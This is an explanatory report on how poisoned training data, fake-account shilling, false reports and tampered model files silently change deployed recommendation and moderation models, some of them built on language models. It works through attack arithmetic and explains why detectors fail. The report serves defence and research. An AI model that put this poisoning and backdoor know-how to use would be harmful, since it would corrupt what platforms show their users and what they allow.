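# Silent Model Drift from Poisoned Data and Tampered Model Files in Recommendation and Moderation Systems

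## How recommendation and moderation models change after deployment

A recommendation model, or recommender, chooses which posts, videos or products a person sees, and in what order. A moderation model estimates whether a post breaks a platform's rules, and the platform then removes the post, demotes it, sends it to a human reviewer or leaves it alone. Both kinds of model learn their decision rules from examples, and they keep learning after release because tastes, products, slang and policies change. As a result, the model in use often differs from the one engineers tested months earlier.

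Most changes to deployed recommendation and moderation models are deliberate, and some are accidental. A few may be caused by an outsider who corrupted the training examples or altered a file that the platform downloaded. *Silent drift* here means a change in a deployed model's decisions that occurs without an error or a visible change in its inputs or prompts.

### How a recommender ranks

The code that X (2026) published for its For You feed shows a whole recommender at work. When someone opens the feed, the system fetches that person's recent likes, replies and shares, along with the list of accounts they follow. It gathers candidate posts from those accounts, and a retrieval model adds posts from everyone else. The retrieval model turns the user and every post into an *embedding*, a list of numbers arranged so that things that go together have similar lists, and picks the posts whose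 embeddings best match the user's. Filters drop duplicates, old posts and blocked authors. A larger model then predicts, for each remaining post, how likely this user is to like it, reply, click, linger, mute the author or report it. The score is a weighted sum of those predictions:

$$\text{score} = \sum_i w_i \, P(\text{action}_i)$$

The system gives positive weights to likes and shares and negative weights to blocks, mutes and reports. It sorts posts by score, keeps the top ones and runs a last check for spam, violence and similar content.

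A small change in a model's predictions can change a post's score substantially. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an AI-assisted reading of a later version of the code and a weaker source than X itself, puts the weights at 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply and about −234 for a report. Suppose the model gives a post a 10% chance of a like, 2% of a reply and 0.05% of a report. The score, before some later adjustments, is 0.05 + 0.10 − 0.117 = 0.033. If retraining lowers the predicted chance of a report to 0.01%, the score for the same post and user under the same formula rises to about 0.127, nearly four times as high.

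Shops do much the same with purchases, and video services with watch time. X has removed all its hand-engineered relevance features and most of its heuristics, so its ranking depends very heavily on what the model learned from engagement.

### How a moderation model decides

*Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes moderation at Meta. The model estimates the probability that a piece of content violates a written policy it is given, and flags the content if that probability reaches a threshold. Engineers set the threshold using labelled examples kept out of training, aiming for a chosen balance between precision (the share of flagged posts that really violate the policy) and recall (the share of violating posts that the model flags).

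A moderation decision can change because the threshold changed or because the model's scores did. If retraining lowers the score of one kind of post from 0.82 to 0.78 while the removal threshold stays at 0.80, those posts will now stay up, and the change won't appear in any error log.

The labels come from people. At Meta, policy staff first label a few hundred examples to set the standard, then spend a couple of months training expert reviewers, who produce a few hundred labels a week, often with several rounds of correction. User reports can also bring posts to reviewers for labeling, and successful appeals yield corrected labels. Expert labels are scarce, so methods that need fewer of them are attractive. Liu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, often matched or beat ordinary fine-tuning on tens of thousands of examples while using only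 a few hundred. With fewer examples, each label has more influence on the model, presumably including the wrong ones.

Human reviewers cannot check all of the models' output. The games platform Roblox reports in *Becoming a founding partner of open source initiative key to online safety* (2025) that its safety models handle more than 4 billion text messages a day, each within milliseconds.

### One update cycle

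The retraining cycle has six stages: collect, filter, train, test, release and log. The *OneReason Technical Report* (2026) describes one such cycle in unusual detail, for a recommender that the Chinese video company Kuaishou runs in its local-services advertising. Daily or hourly jobs collect user behaviour, user profiles and item content, and a pipeline cleans the data and turns it into features. Kuaishou trains the model periodically on new items, mixed with general text so that the model keeps its other abilities, and daily on that day's user interactions. The latest checkpoint (a saved copy of the model's weights) predicts offline what each user is likely to want next, and the system stores those items in a database, from which a live ranking model retrieves them. The system then logs what users do next, and the logs become data for the next round of training.

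Kuaishou tested its new system for ten days on 5% of traffic, with another 5% as the control group. A ten-day experiment cannot fit between two daily updates, so any check on a daily checkpoint has to be much quicker.

Industrial recommenders can refresh their data every day, but their designs change more slowly. *AgentX* (2026) puts the release cycle for design changes at weeks, and *AutoLR* (2026) describes a human launch review that a candidate must pass before it gets full traffic. *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance from the US National Security Agency, the FBI and other agencies, calls for verification and validation each time new data or user feedback enters a model, which for a recommender like Kuaishou's means every day.

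Kuaishou's system also falls back to the older recommender if the new model's results are unavailable. This protects against a crash, but a corrupted model that keeps returning well-formed lists of real items would not trigger the fallback.

Outsiders can influence nearly every stage, and downloaded components enter at several.

| Stage | How outsiders can write to it | Downloaded components that may enter |
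|---|---|---|
| Collect | Clicks, purchases, watch time, posts, item descriptions, reports, appeals | Text and image encoders that turn items into embeddings |
| Filter | Indirectly, by making forged activity resemble real activity | Language models that clean or rewrite the data |
| Train | Labels from contractors, datasets from suppliers | Language-model backbones, open-weight moderation models |
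| Test | Behaviour of the users in the trial | Models that grade outputs |
| Release | Control of an account or server that supplies model files | Weights, tokenizers, configuration, loading code |
| Log | Reactions to whatever the model showed | Usually none |

### Parts that come from elsewhere

Large companies build on downloaded models. Kuaishou's recommender starts from Qwen3, an open-weight language model from Alibaba (anyone can download its weights). The encoder that represents its items starts from Qwen3-VL, a related model that also processes images. Another open-source language model rewrites raw user profiles into fluent text for training. This last model never serves users, but its output is part of the recommender's training data, so a fault in it would reach the recommender looking like ordinary data.

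Liu and colleagues built their moderation models at Meta on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-8B and tested them on tasks drawn from production data. Roblox (2025) checks both the prompts and the outputs of its text-generation service with its Roblox Guard model. According to *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models*, Roblox Guard is built on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Developers also reuse smaller components. In *Encoded but Exposed*, Beková and Alves (2026) list six text encoders from the public site Hugging Face that recommender developers commonly use off the shelf.

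Roblox has released the weights of Roblox Guard, which is built on Llama, so another platform may run a model that has already passed through two companies. ROOST, a non-profit that distributes open safety tools, offers Sentinel, Roblox's child-grooming detector, in a form that other teams can tune on their own labelled data. According to the NSA guidance, bad training data can compromise both the model trained on it and any model later built on that one.

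### The feedback loop

A recommendation model influences the data used to train its successor. People mostly interact with what an app shows them, so an item that the model ranks low gets few views and clicks, and the next model's training data contains little evidence in its favour. An item ranked near the top gets clicks partly because of its position. Platforms counteract this to some extent. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, X's code contains an exploration rule that can lift one little-seen post by a small author to around slot 15 or 16 of the feed, where it has a chance to gather views and clicks.

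The loop can also amplify an attack. Suppose forged clicks push a mediocre product into more lists. Real shoppers then see it, and some of them click, which adds genuine clicks to the log. If the platform later deletes the forged clicks, the genuine clicks they caused remain.

Moderation systems also have a feedback loop, because reviewers tend to see posts that the model flagged or that somebody reported or appealed. If the model wrongly passes a post and nobody reports it, the post gets no label that could correct the next model. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards institute NIST, lists feedback loops between people and AI among the things that are still hard to capture through monitoring.

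### Four kinds of change, and chance

For an input $x$, the model $f$ makes the decision $f(x)$, and the correct answer is $y$. For example, $f$ could be a moderation model that reads posts about cryptocurrency.

A new coin launches and its name fills the posts. The mix of $x$ has changed while $f$ has not. This is *data drift*.

Next, the platform bans the promotion of cryptocurrency. Posts that were allowed before the ban now violate the policy, so the relation between $x$ and $y$ has changed, which machine-learning writers often call concept drift. The model still gives its old answer, which is now wrong. *Case as Judge* (2026) explains that moderation is especially prone to this because the right decision on the same content depends on the platform, the culture and the current policy.

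Engineers respond with an authorised update, which replaces $f$ with a new model $f'$ but need not change the weights. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* describes an internal moderation tool that reasons from a written policy, so staff can change the policy in production faster than they could retrain a classifier. *Case as Judge* proposes keeping the model frozen and updating a library of precedents instead. A record of authorised changes therefore has to cover policy texts, case libraries and thresholds as well as weights. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* quotes Elon Musk's pledge to republish the code for X's feed every four weeks with notes on what changed, but notes on code would not record what the model learned from recent clicks.

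A malicious change also replaces $f$ with some $f'$, but here an attacker chose part of the difference.

"Drift" in the technical literature usually means changes in the data or in the correct answers. The NSA guidance follows that usage and treats data drift and poisoned data as separate risks. Silent drift is a change in $f$ itself from any cause, including chance. Xu and Yang (2023), in *Pretrained Embeddings for E-commerce Machine Learning*, trained the same embedding model ten times on the same data with the same settings. The training loss followed almost the same path each time, but most of the numbers in an item's embedding varied widely between runs. Training starts from random values and mainly determines how embeddings relate to one another, so the individual numbers can differ. A second model that uses those numbers directly can then give unstable results. A changed decision after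 retraining is therefore weak evidence of an attack on its own.

CPO Magazine reports a rule of thumb from the NSA guidance that data drift shows up as a slow loss of accuracy and poisoning as sharp spikes. This is a sensible first guess, but an attacker can poison data slowly, and a news event can change what people post within an hour.

### Poisoning, backdoors and artifacts

*Poisoning* means corrupting the examples, labels or feedback that a model learns from, so that it learns something the attacker wants. The attacker does not need to break in, because clicks from fake accounts and false reports from users become training data. *AlignPoison* (Zhang, Duan et al., 2026) distinguishes untargeted poisoning, which degrades recommendations in general, from targeted poisoning, which promotes a chosen item. It measures the poisoned share of the data as $r = |D_{\text{poison}}| / |D'|$, the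 number of injected user histories divided by the size of the training set after the injection.

A *backdoor* is a learned or inserted behaviour that appears only in the presence of a particular word, item or context, called the *trigger*. Attackers can plant one by poisoning data or editing a model file. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a seller who wants a product to appear just after shoppers have interacted with a very popular item, which acts as the trigger. Shoppers who don't interact with that item get much the same recommendations as before, so the platform's overall accuracy figures change relatively little.

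An *artifact* is any file delivered as part of a model. The weights are the largest, but a language model also comes with a configuration file, a tokenizer, a chat template, and often some loading code. The tokenizer splits text into the units the model reads, and the chat template is a small program that turns messages into the exact text the model reads. Platforms commonly download these files from a *model hub*, a public site such as Hugging Face. Someone who alters one of these files can change the model's decisions without access to its training data.

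### Why prompt inspection misses these changes

Operators of language models commonly screen inputs. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes how Meta's Llama Guard models check users' prompts for jailbreaks (wording meant to get a model to break its rules) and replies for toxic content.

Inspecting a poisoned recommender's inputs and outputs reveals nothing unusual, because the input is an ordinary shopping history and the output is a list of real products. A corrupted moderation model likewise takes in an ordinary post and returns "no violation". In the recommender attack that Zhang and colleagues study, the attacker only adds user histories to the training data and leaves the prompts, item descriptions and tokenizer unchanged.

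A filter that examines only the input $x$ cannot detect a change in the model, because $x$ is the same before and after. A backdoor's trigger can be a best-selling product or a common word, which a filter would have no reason to block unless someone already knew it was the trigger. The change becomes visible when someone runs the same $x$ through the old and new models and compares their decisions, but a backdoor shows up only if $x$ contains the trigger.

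## How fake accounts and clicks shift a recommender

Recommenders train on clicks, purchases and watch time, so someone who controls a few accounts can influence the next update. The size of the shift in recommendations depends heavily on which combinations of items those accounts interact with.

### Why co-occurrence carries influence

Many recommenders use *collaborative filtering*, which predicts what a person will like from the choices of people with overlapping histories. In a simple version, the system counts how many people bought both of two items and corrects for how popular each item is. Cosine similarity is a common way to do this:

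$$\text{sim}(A,T)=\frac{n_{AT}}{\sqrt{n_A \, n_T}}$$

Here $n_A$ and $n_T$ are the numbers of accounts that bought items A and T, and $n_{AT}$ is the number that bought both. Suppose item T has 20 buyers, a popular item A has 400, and 2 people bought both. The similarity is 2/√(20×400) ≈ 0.02, so the shop has little reason to show T to people who bought A. If 20 fake accounts then buy both items, T has 40 buyers, A has 420, and 22 accounts have bought both, so the similarity rises to 22/√(40×420) ≈ 0.17.

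That is enough to rank T above a legitimate competitor with 100 buyers, 30 of whom also bought A. The competitor's similarity to A is about 0.15 both before and after the attack. Only two real customers bought both T and A.

Twenty accounts have this much effect because T is obscure. If T had 2,000 buyers and shared 40 of them with A, the same accounts would only raise the similarity from about 0.045 to 0.065. A's popularity also helps the attacker, because A's sales rise by just 5%, which looks like normal weekly variation, and everyone who buys A might be shown T.

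### The same signal in models that learn

Matrix factorisation replaces the counts with learned vectors. The model gives each user $u$ a vector $\mathbf{e}_u$ and each item $i$ a vector $\mathbf{e}_i$, and scores each pair by their dot product. Training adjusts the vectors until items that people chose score higher than items they didn't. A fake account that bought both A and T pulls both items' vectors towards its own, and so towards each other. Real users who score highly with A then tend to score more highly with T too.

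Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-aware Dual-promotion Poisoning Attack on Sequential Recommendation*, write out this pull for a widely used training objective called Bayesian personalised ranking. Each training step changes the vector of a chosen item as follows:

$$\mathbf{e}_i \leftarrow \mathbf{e}_i + \alpha \sum \left(1-\sigma(\Delta)\right)\mathbf{e}_u$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets the size of the step, and $\Delta$ is the margin by which the chosen item outscores one that the user did not choose. The function $\sigma$ maps that margin to a value between 0 and 1. The factor $1-\sigma(\Delta)$ is close to 0 when the model already scores the chosen item far above the other one, so the update is small, and close to 1 when the model scores it far below. An unlikely purchase therefore moves an item's vector more than a predictable one does, which again helps someone promote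 an item that nobody was buying.

A sequential recommender also uses the order of items in a user's history. It estimates how likely each item is to come next given the items so far, so histories in which item T comes right after item A raise the probability of T for people who have just looked at A.

Generative recommenders produce the next item much as a language model produces the next word. Each item has a short code made of several tokens. The model generates a code one token at a time, keeps the most probable candidates and looks up the items they stand for. In the system that Zhang and colleagues attacked with AlignPoison, related products can share part of a code. For example, a digital caliper and a digital angle gauge have the same first token. Poisoned histories train such a model to follow item A's code with item T's. The link is spread across the model's weights, so an engineer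 cannot look it up in a table of item pairs.

### From shilling to triggered promotion

Using fake profiles to change recommendations is called a *shilling attack*, after the shill, a seller's accomplice who poses as a keen customer. *IndirectAD* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) traces the literature back to work in 2004 that used random and average ratings as camouflage. Later attacks associated the target item with bestsellers, pushed a rival's item down (a "nuke" attack) or coordinated groups of accounts. From about 2016, researchers optimised the fake data against a model, and later they trained neural networks to generate it.

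The newest attacks automate more of the work. *Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses AI models to write plausible reviews to accompany the fake ratings. *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which a coordinating AI agent directs worker agents that switch roles as they promote an item. This attack outperformed earlier ones that used the same number of fake profiles, and it made representative detectors less effective.

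An attacker's goal largely determines how visible the attack is. Degrading the whole system lowers recommendation accuracy for all users, and accuracy is the metric a platform is most likely to track.

Promoting one item to everyone is more useful to a seller, but it also leaves detectable signs. A recommendation list has a fixed number of places, so an item forced into everyone's list pushes out something that people wanted. Zhao and colleagues show that the usual attack objective therefore conflicts with the recommender's own objective, and that accuracy drops noticeably. They designed their attack to reduce this drop by also keeping users' preferred items near the top. Even so, the target's exposure share (the fraction of all recommendation lists that include it) still has to rise sharply.

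Promoting the target only after a trigger item avoids most of this. If a fraction $\mu$ of users have just interacted with the trigger, and the target's chance of appearing in their lists rises by $\ell$, its overall exposure share rises by only $\mu \times \ell$. With $\mu$ at 0.5% and a rise of 37 percentage points, the overall share goes up by less than 0.2 points. Overall accuracy changes little for the same reason. Monitoring each item's exposure, covered in a later section, can catch this only if the exposure is broken down by context.

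Keeping a promotion inside one group takes some effort, however. In *Spattack*, Yan, Hao and colleagues (2026) ran existing attacks aimed at a subgroup and found that adding malicious accounts also raised exposure among other users. The groups' histories overlap, so the model cannot fully separate them. Their own attack used 0.1% malicious users and kept the effect on other users to a minimum. It works on federated recommenders, in which each user's device trains on its own data and uploads updates to the shared model. The attacker can therefore upload crafted updates directly, which gives much more control than clicks alone.

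An attacker can also plant a triggered promotion without fake accounts, by building it into a pre-trained recommender before a platform downloads it.

### IndirectAD and the number of accounts

A long-standing objection to this research is that the attacks need too many fake accounts. According to Mao and colleagues, earlier attacks typically needed fake accounts equal to more than 1% of the user base, or over 10,000 accounts on a service with a million users. With IndirectAD, they tested whether an attack could still have an effect at 0.05%, or 500 accounts on the same service.

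IndirectAD connects the target to a second item that is easier to promote to the intended audience, so the target benefits when the second item rises. Mao and colleagues call the second item a trigger, but they don't restrict the target's promotion to people who have interacted with it, so it acts more as a bridge than as a backdoor trigger.

The experiments used three recommenders: WRMF, which uses matrix factorisation, and two neural networks called ItemAE and Mult-VAE. The data came from Amazon's book and art-supply reviews, the games shop Steam, and MovieLens-1M, a standard collection of a million film ratings. The hit rate is the share of real users in a chosen group who got the target item among their top 20 recommendations. On Amazon Books with WRMF, the hit rate was 1.14% when fake accounts made up 0.1% of users and 0.38% when they made up 0.05%. With an older fake-profile attack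 using the same number of accounts, the hit rate was zero at both levels, as it was without any attack.

These percentages represent very few people. The 0.1% attack on Amazon Books used ten fake accounts, and the 0.05% attack used five. Mao and colleagues calculated these ratios on half of the dataset's 21,965 users, so the fake accounts' share of the whole dataset is about half as large. The chosen group was a cluster of users with similar tastes. All the nonzero hit rates for that group are multiples of 0.0952%, or one person in 1,050, so 1.14% probably means twelve people and 0.38% four. When the audience was a random third of users, the hit rates fell to 0.40% and 0.01%.

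The MovieLens results are harder to interpret. The target already reached 5.4% of the group with no attack, and three fake accounts raised this to 6.5%. But the unattacked WRMF model scored 5.8% in the companion experiment, so the hit rate can vary by 0.4 percentage points without an attack.

The result is more useful as a measure of the model's sensitivity than as a model for advertising, since ten accounts reached only twelve people. The model had shown the item to nobody in the group, but after a handful of accounts joined the training data, the item entered some people's lists. Mao and colleagues warn against reading this as direct evidence about large commercial platforms, where an attacker would also have to pay for accounts and get past bot detection and fraud checks.

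### AlignPoison and promotion after a trigger

Zhang and colleagues report much larger effects for generative recommenders. Their test system used Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open-weight language model, to generate the item codes. They drew the targets from the least popular fifth of the catalogue and the triggers from the twenty most popular items. To measure the attack, they gave a clean model and a poisoned model the same user histories, each ending in the trigger, and compared how often the target appeared in the top ten recommendations.

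On Amazon's industrial and scientific products, poisoning 0.5% of the training data raised that rate by 36.7 percentage points. The dataset has about 36,600 training interactions, so 0.5% is fewer than 200 injected histories. Most of the gain was in the top three recommendations, where the rate rose by 28.8 points.

| Dataset | Rise in top-10 hits after the trigger, 0.5% poisoned | Same, 1% poisoned | Ordinary top-10 hit rate, clean model | Same, 0.5% poisoned | Same, 1% poisoned |
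|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon industrial | 36.7 points | 52.4 points | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Amazon office | 21.5 points | 33.9 points | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| MicroLens short videos | 23.2 points | 23.0 points | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

The right-hand columns show how often the ten recommendations included the item a user chose next, for histories that do not end in a trigger. On the two Amazon datasets, the rate barely moved. The models with 0.5% poisoning scored slightly higher than the clean ones, probably because of ordinary variation between training runs. On the video dataset, the rate fell from 0.06 to 0.04, which could make the attack easier to notice. That is a loss of about a third, but the figures are rounded to two decimals, so the true loss could be a good deal smaller or larger.

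Most of the effect comes from pairing the target with the trigger, a popular item, rather than from making the target appear more often in the data. In a preliminary test on the industrial products, histories with random contents that included the target but not the trigger raised hits by 0.1 points at 1% poisoning. The same share of histories with both items raised hits by 43.3 points.

In one example, a shopper's history contains cutting oil, a digital angle gauge and a digital caliper, which is the trigger. The clean model recommends a humidity monitor first, and the target, a metal hose clamp, is absent from its top 50. The poisoned model ranks the clamp first and the humidity monitor second for the same prompt. A hose clamp is a reasonable recommendation for someone who buys workshop tools, so the change may not look suspicious. The researchers chose this case as an illustration, so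 it is weak evidence of how often such large jumps happen.

Zhang and colleagues also note that they measured recommendation quality on histories without a trigger, but not how often the model recommended the target for those histories, so the promotion may have reached other shoppers. If it did, an exposure monitor would have more evidence of the attack than the accuracy figures suggest.

### How detectors look for fake profiles

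Fake-profile detectors look for accounts that behave differently from real customers, or too much like one another. The older ones compute a few statistics for each account, such as how far its ratings stray from the average. Others examine groups of accounts, because accounts that one program controls often have similar histories.

*Catch the Black Sheep* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2015) proposed a detector that does not assume any particular kind of attack. It treats accounts and items as a network and starts from a few suspicious points. Over many rounds, it spreads suspicion scores from accounts to the items they interacted with, and from those items to other accounts. It then flags the accounts with high final scores as suspects.

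AlignPoison ran this detector on its injected users. With the threshold set to wrongly flag 1% of genuine users, the detector caught between 0 and 1.2% of the fake ones, about as many as flagging 1% of accounts at random would have caught.

The detector works much better against older attacks. In *SemanticShield*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested it on six of them, and it caught between 77% and 95% of fake users on average, depending on the dataset, while flagging fewer than 2% of genuine ones. One likely reason for the difference is that AlignPoison's fake users share a very popular item with hundreds or thousands of real customers, so any suspicion that passes through that item is spread thinly among them. The accounts from which suspicion spreads also matter. The AlignPoison test started with five that had unusual activity or rare items, and if none was fake, suspicion spread from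 genuine users.

The same detector did worse than guessing against IndirectAD. Mao and colleagues report its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen fake account gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the detector's best AUC was 0.22, so it usually rated the fake accounts as less suspicious than real customers. Reversing the scores would have given a fairly useful detector, but an operator without a set of known fakes would have no reason to do that.

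Other detectors use the recommender's internal representation of each history. *Auditing Representation-Space Fraud Detection* (Swarup, Shrivastava and Thakur, 2026) proves that no such detector can beat chance if fake profiles differ from real ones only in ways the representation discards. In the paper's experiments on MovieLens, detectors reached an AUC of 0.94 to 1.00 against artificially generated profiles, but only 0.48 to 0.51 against profiles copied from real users with a few target items added. The detectors' stated confidence was also badly wrong on the copied profiles, so it did not reveal the failure.

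A much simpler check did find the copies. For each profile, Swarup and colleagues looked for the most similar other profile, measuring similarity as the number of items two profiles share divided by the number of distinct items across both. A copy of a 50-item history with two items added scores 50/52, or 0.96, against its original. This check reached an AUC of 0.92 to 0.97 in all four copied-profile tests. It needs only the raw logs and no training, but a platform with a million accounts has about 500 billion pairs to compare, so it would need a faster approximate search. The check is also unlikely to catch fake profiles that aren't copied from other profiles.

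### Defences that use item content and item links

Language models let detectors consider what the items are, which older detectors ignored. SemanticShield, by Li and colleagues, first runs low-compute filters to pick out accounts that are unusually similar to another account or unusually interested in unpopular items. A small language model then uses the titles and descriptions in each suspect's history to assess whether a real person would plausibly have chosen those items. SemanticShield caught 99% to 100% of fake users on average across the six older attacks, and at least 96.7% on two attacks absent from its training data.

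Those figures have two limitations. First, the language model checks only the accounts that the lightweight filters flag, so an attack that looks ordinary enough to pass them escapes the whole system. Second, the tests set the number of fake users at 1% of genuine ones. On the news dataset, which has 50,000 users, that means 500 fakes, and a false-alarm rate of 0.24% means about 120 genuine users wrongly flagged. If an attacker used IndirectAD's 0.05%, there would be 25 fakes and still about 120 false alarms.

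With odds like these, deleting every flagged account would do more harm than good. LoRec, a defence described in the survey *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), instead uses a language model to estimate how likely each user is to be fraudulent and gives suspicious users less weight in training. A mistake therefore only reduces a genuine customer's influence over the model. The survey also describes P-Scanner, which looks for abnormal item titles. That would help against sellers who tamper with product text, but not against AlignPoison, which doesn't change the text.

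*Retrieval-Augmented Purifier for Robust LLM-Empowered Recommendation* (2025) proposes cleaning a user's history just before the recommender reads it. The method builds a graph of which items go together, then uses it to find and replace items that seem out of place. This suits cases where someone has tampered with a real user's history. It is less suited to poisoned training data, because the user's history is genuine and the fault is in the model. A graph built from the same poisoned logs would also contain the false links between items.

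The link between the items may be easier to find than the fake accounts. Mao and colleagues suggest watching for sudden changes in how often pairs of items occur together, especially when one of them is unpopular. A standard measure is *lift*, which divides the number of people who bought both items by the number expected if the purchases were unrelated. In a shop with 10,000 customers, the lift between T and A in the earlier example is 10,000×2/(20×400) = 2.5. After the twenty fake accounts are added, it rises to about 13.

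A high lift alone is weak evidence of manipulation. An item with three buyers, one of whom happened to buy A, has a lift of 8.3, and a large catalogue has many such items. Twenty new joint purchases within a few days are stronger evidence, particularly if the accounts are new and have little else in common. A film adaptation or a bundle offer can cause the same jump, so an alert is a reason to check the accounts before the next training run uses their data.

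### What changes on a real platform

Large platforms are harder to manipulate than the small benchmarks used in the laboratory, partly because real customers buy a popular item alongside many others. If A had 40,000 buyers instead of 400, and everything else in the example stayed the same, twenty fake accounts would raise its similarity to T to only 0.017. T would be competing with items that share thousands of real customers with A.

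A deployed system also has more stages than the models in these experiments. X's feed, for example, filters candidates and subtracts points for predicted mutes and reports, so an unwelcome post can lose the ranking it gained. The experiments also stop after measuring the poisoned model's lists, so they leave out the feedback loop, which could strengthen the false link or erase it if real shoppers ignore the target.

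The attacker also has to get past account controls. Platforms limit registrations per device or internet address, look for automated behaviour, and check whether the timing of an account's activity is consistent with one person using it. Neither IndirectAD nor AlignPoison was tested against a full set of these defences. Limiting queries seems less promising. AlignPoison needs to query the recommender before the attack, but on the video dataset it achieved nearly its full effect with a budget of 100 queries.

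There is evidence that attackers can shift what live recommenders suggest. Mao and colleagues cite a 2013 study that used forged web requests to inject fake clicks on YouTube, Google and Amazon, and a 2017 study that attacked YouTube, Amazon, eBay and Yelp. Those systems have changed a great deal since then. Yang and colleagues add that Amazon, Sony and eBay have reported shilling attacks.

Fake activity has been cheap for years, and the best recent evidence comes from social media. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*, which Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts wrote for NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, tests how well platforms resist commercial manipulation. Small Wars Journal's *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (2026) describes it as the centre's sixth annual evaluation. PPC Land's *Cheap bots overwhelm platforms despite years of detection promises* reports that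 the centre bought fake engagement on seven platforms, including Facebook, YouTube, TikTok and X, between September and November 2025. For about €252, it got more than 100,000 units of engagement from over 30,000 fake accounts, or roughly a quarter of a cent per unit. Four weeks later, most of the accounts and engagement were still active on most of the platforms. VKontakte, a Russian network, had the highest removal rate, at 96%.

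Enforcement raises prices because sellers must replace accounts that platforms remove, and they pass the cost on to buyers, according to Euromaidan Press' *NATO CoE's experiment*, an account of an earlier test by the same centre. More than 90% of the engagement bought through such services had a commercial purpose.

The 2025 figures show that large numbers of fake accounts can survive on major platforms, but not that the purchased likes changed anyone's recommendations, since a platform can leave an account active and still exclude its activity from training. A shop recommender trained only on paid orders costs more to manipulate than a feed trained on clicks, although a seller who buys their own product through fake accounts gets much of the money back.

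## How false reports and labels shift a moderation model

People outside a platform supply many of the labels its moderation models learn from, through reports, contract annotation and appeals. *Label flipping* means changing a label without changing the content. *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (2025) lists people who could do this, including an employee at a data supplier and an attacker who controls some of the crowd workers.

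### Two directions of attack

Some attackers try to teach the model that violating content is acceptable. Spammers, for example, report their own messages as legitimate. Bursztein (2018) calls this model skewing in *Attacks against machine learning*, an overview based on Google's anti-abuse work.

Some attackers instead try to get legitimate content punished, which Bursztein calls feedback weaponization. Competitors and people seeking revenge often do this through mass reporting, in which many accounts report the same post or person. *Online Influence Campaigns* (2025) notes that this tactic often targets political figures and that some writers call it "DDoS 2.0", after attacks that overload a server with requests.

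Mass reporting can get posts hidden without changing any model. If a platform hides every post that gets 50 reports, 50 accounts can hide a post until a reviewer restores it. If the reports become training labels, the next model may also flag similar posts by people whom nobody reported.

### How 300 reports get a phrase past a filter

Consider a simple spam filter that estimates how likely a message is to be spam from one phrase. The phrase appears in 400 messages labelled spam and 100 labelled legitimate:

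$$p=\frac{400}{400+100}=0.80$$

The filter blocks messages with an estimate of 0.70 or above, so it blocks messages containing this phrase. A spammer then sends 300 more messages containing the phrase and has fake accounts report them all as legitimate. With correct labels, the estimate would have risen to 700/800, or about 0.88. With the false labels, it falls to 400/800, or 0.50, and the filter lets messages containing the phrase through.

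Suppose the 300 reports came from 10 accounts, 30 from each, and the platform uses at most 5 reports from each account as training labels. Then 50 reports count and the estimate is 400/550, or 0.73, which is still above the threshold. Bursztein recommends either a cap like this or weights that shrink as an account reports more. If an account's second report counted as a half, its third as a third and so on, its 30 reports would count as about 4, and the estimate would be 0.74.

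An attacker needs only a few more accounts to overcome the cap. Pushing the estimate below 0.70 takes 72 false labels, which 15 accounts can supply at 5 each. With 60 accounts, the attacker gets the full effect of the original 300 reports. If the cap resets every week, the original 10 accounts can cross the threshold in the second week, unless honest users are also labelling the phrase.

Spammers have used large numbers of accounts to vote that spam is legitimate. In *Using All the Tools at Our Disposal to Stop Spam Scams* (Scarrow, 2010), Microsoft described a lawsuit alleging that the defendants opened millions of Hotmail accounts and hired people to mark spam as legitimate. Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011), in *Spam or ham?*, studied four months of votes at a large webmail provider, where bots were using compromised accounts to vote "not spam", and found 1.1 million suspect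 accounts. Even with a cap of 5 votes per account, that many accounts could cast 5.5 million votes. A compromised account may also have years of honest use behind it, so a system that trusts established accounts would trust its votes too.

### What spam filters have faced

SpamBayes, a popular open-source filter, scored individual words much like the filter in the example. In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* that an attacker who controlled 1% of its training messages could make it useless. They took 10,000 emails, half of them spam, and added 101 attack emails filled with 90,000 common words from online discussion groups. After retraining, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail.

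The attack emails were correctly labeled as spam, but they contained words that also occur in ordinary mail, so training raised the spam scores of those words. A reviewer checking the labels would have found no errors. The emails' size was a better clue, since about 200 of them contained more than six times as many words as the original 10,000 emails combined.

Nelson and colleagues also tested a focused attack, which blocks one expected message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. The attacker sends spam containing words likely to appear in the bid. When the attacker guessed 30% of the words correctly, the filter changed its decision on 60% of the 20 target messages.

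Their main defence trained a small filter with and without each new message, then rejected messages that caused many more errors on known mail. It caught every dictionary-style attack email and wrongly rejected none of 120 ordinary spam messages. It could not detect the focused attack emails, because the message they were meant to block had not arrived yet and so wasn't in the test.

Securelist's *How and why do we attack our own Anti-Spam?* reports a similar test by the security company Kaspersky on its own neural network, which quarantines suspicious email based on its technical headers. The researchers added spam with headers that imitated those of a chosen company. Once this spam made up more than 5% of the data, the model tended strongly to quarantine the company's genuine mail, yet precision and recall hardly changed. The test data contained the same share of poisoned examples, also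 labelled spam, so a model that had learned the false pattern was scored as correct on them.

Kaspersky points out that 5% of 100 million emails is 5 million, which its monitoring would probably detect. With a timestamp in the headers as a trigger, 0.1%, or 100,000 emails, was enough.

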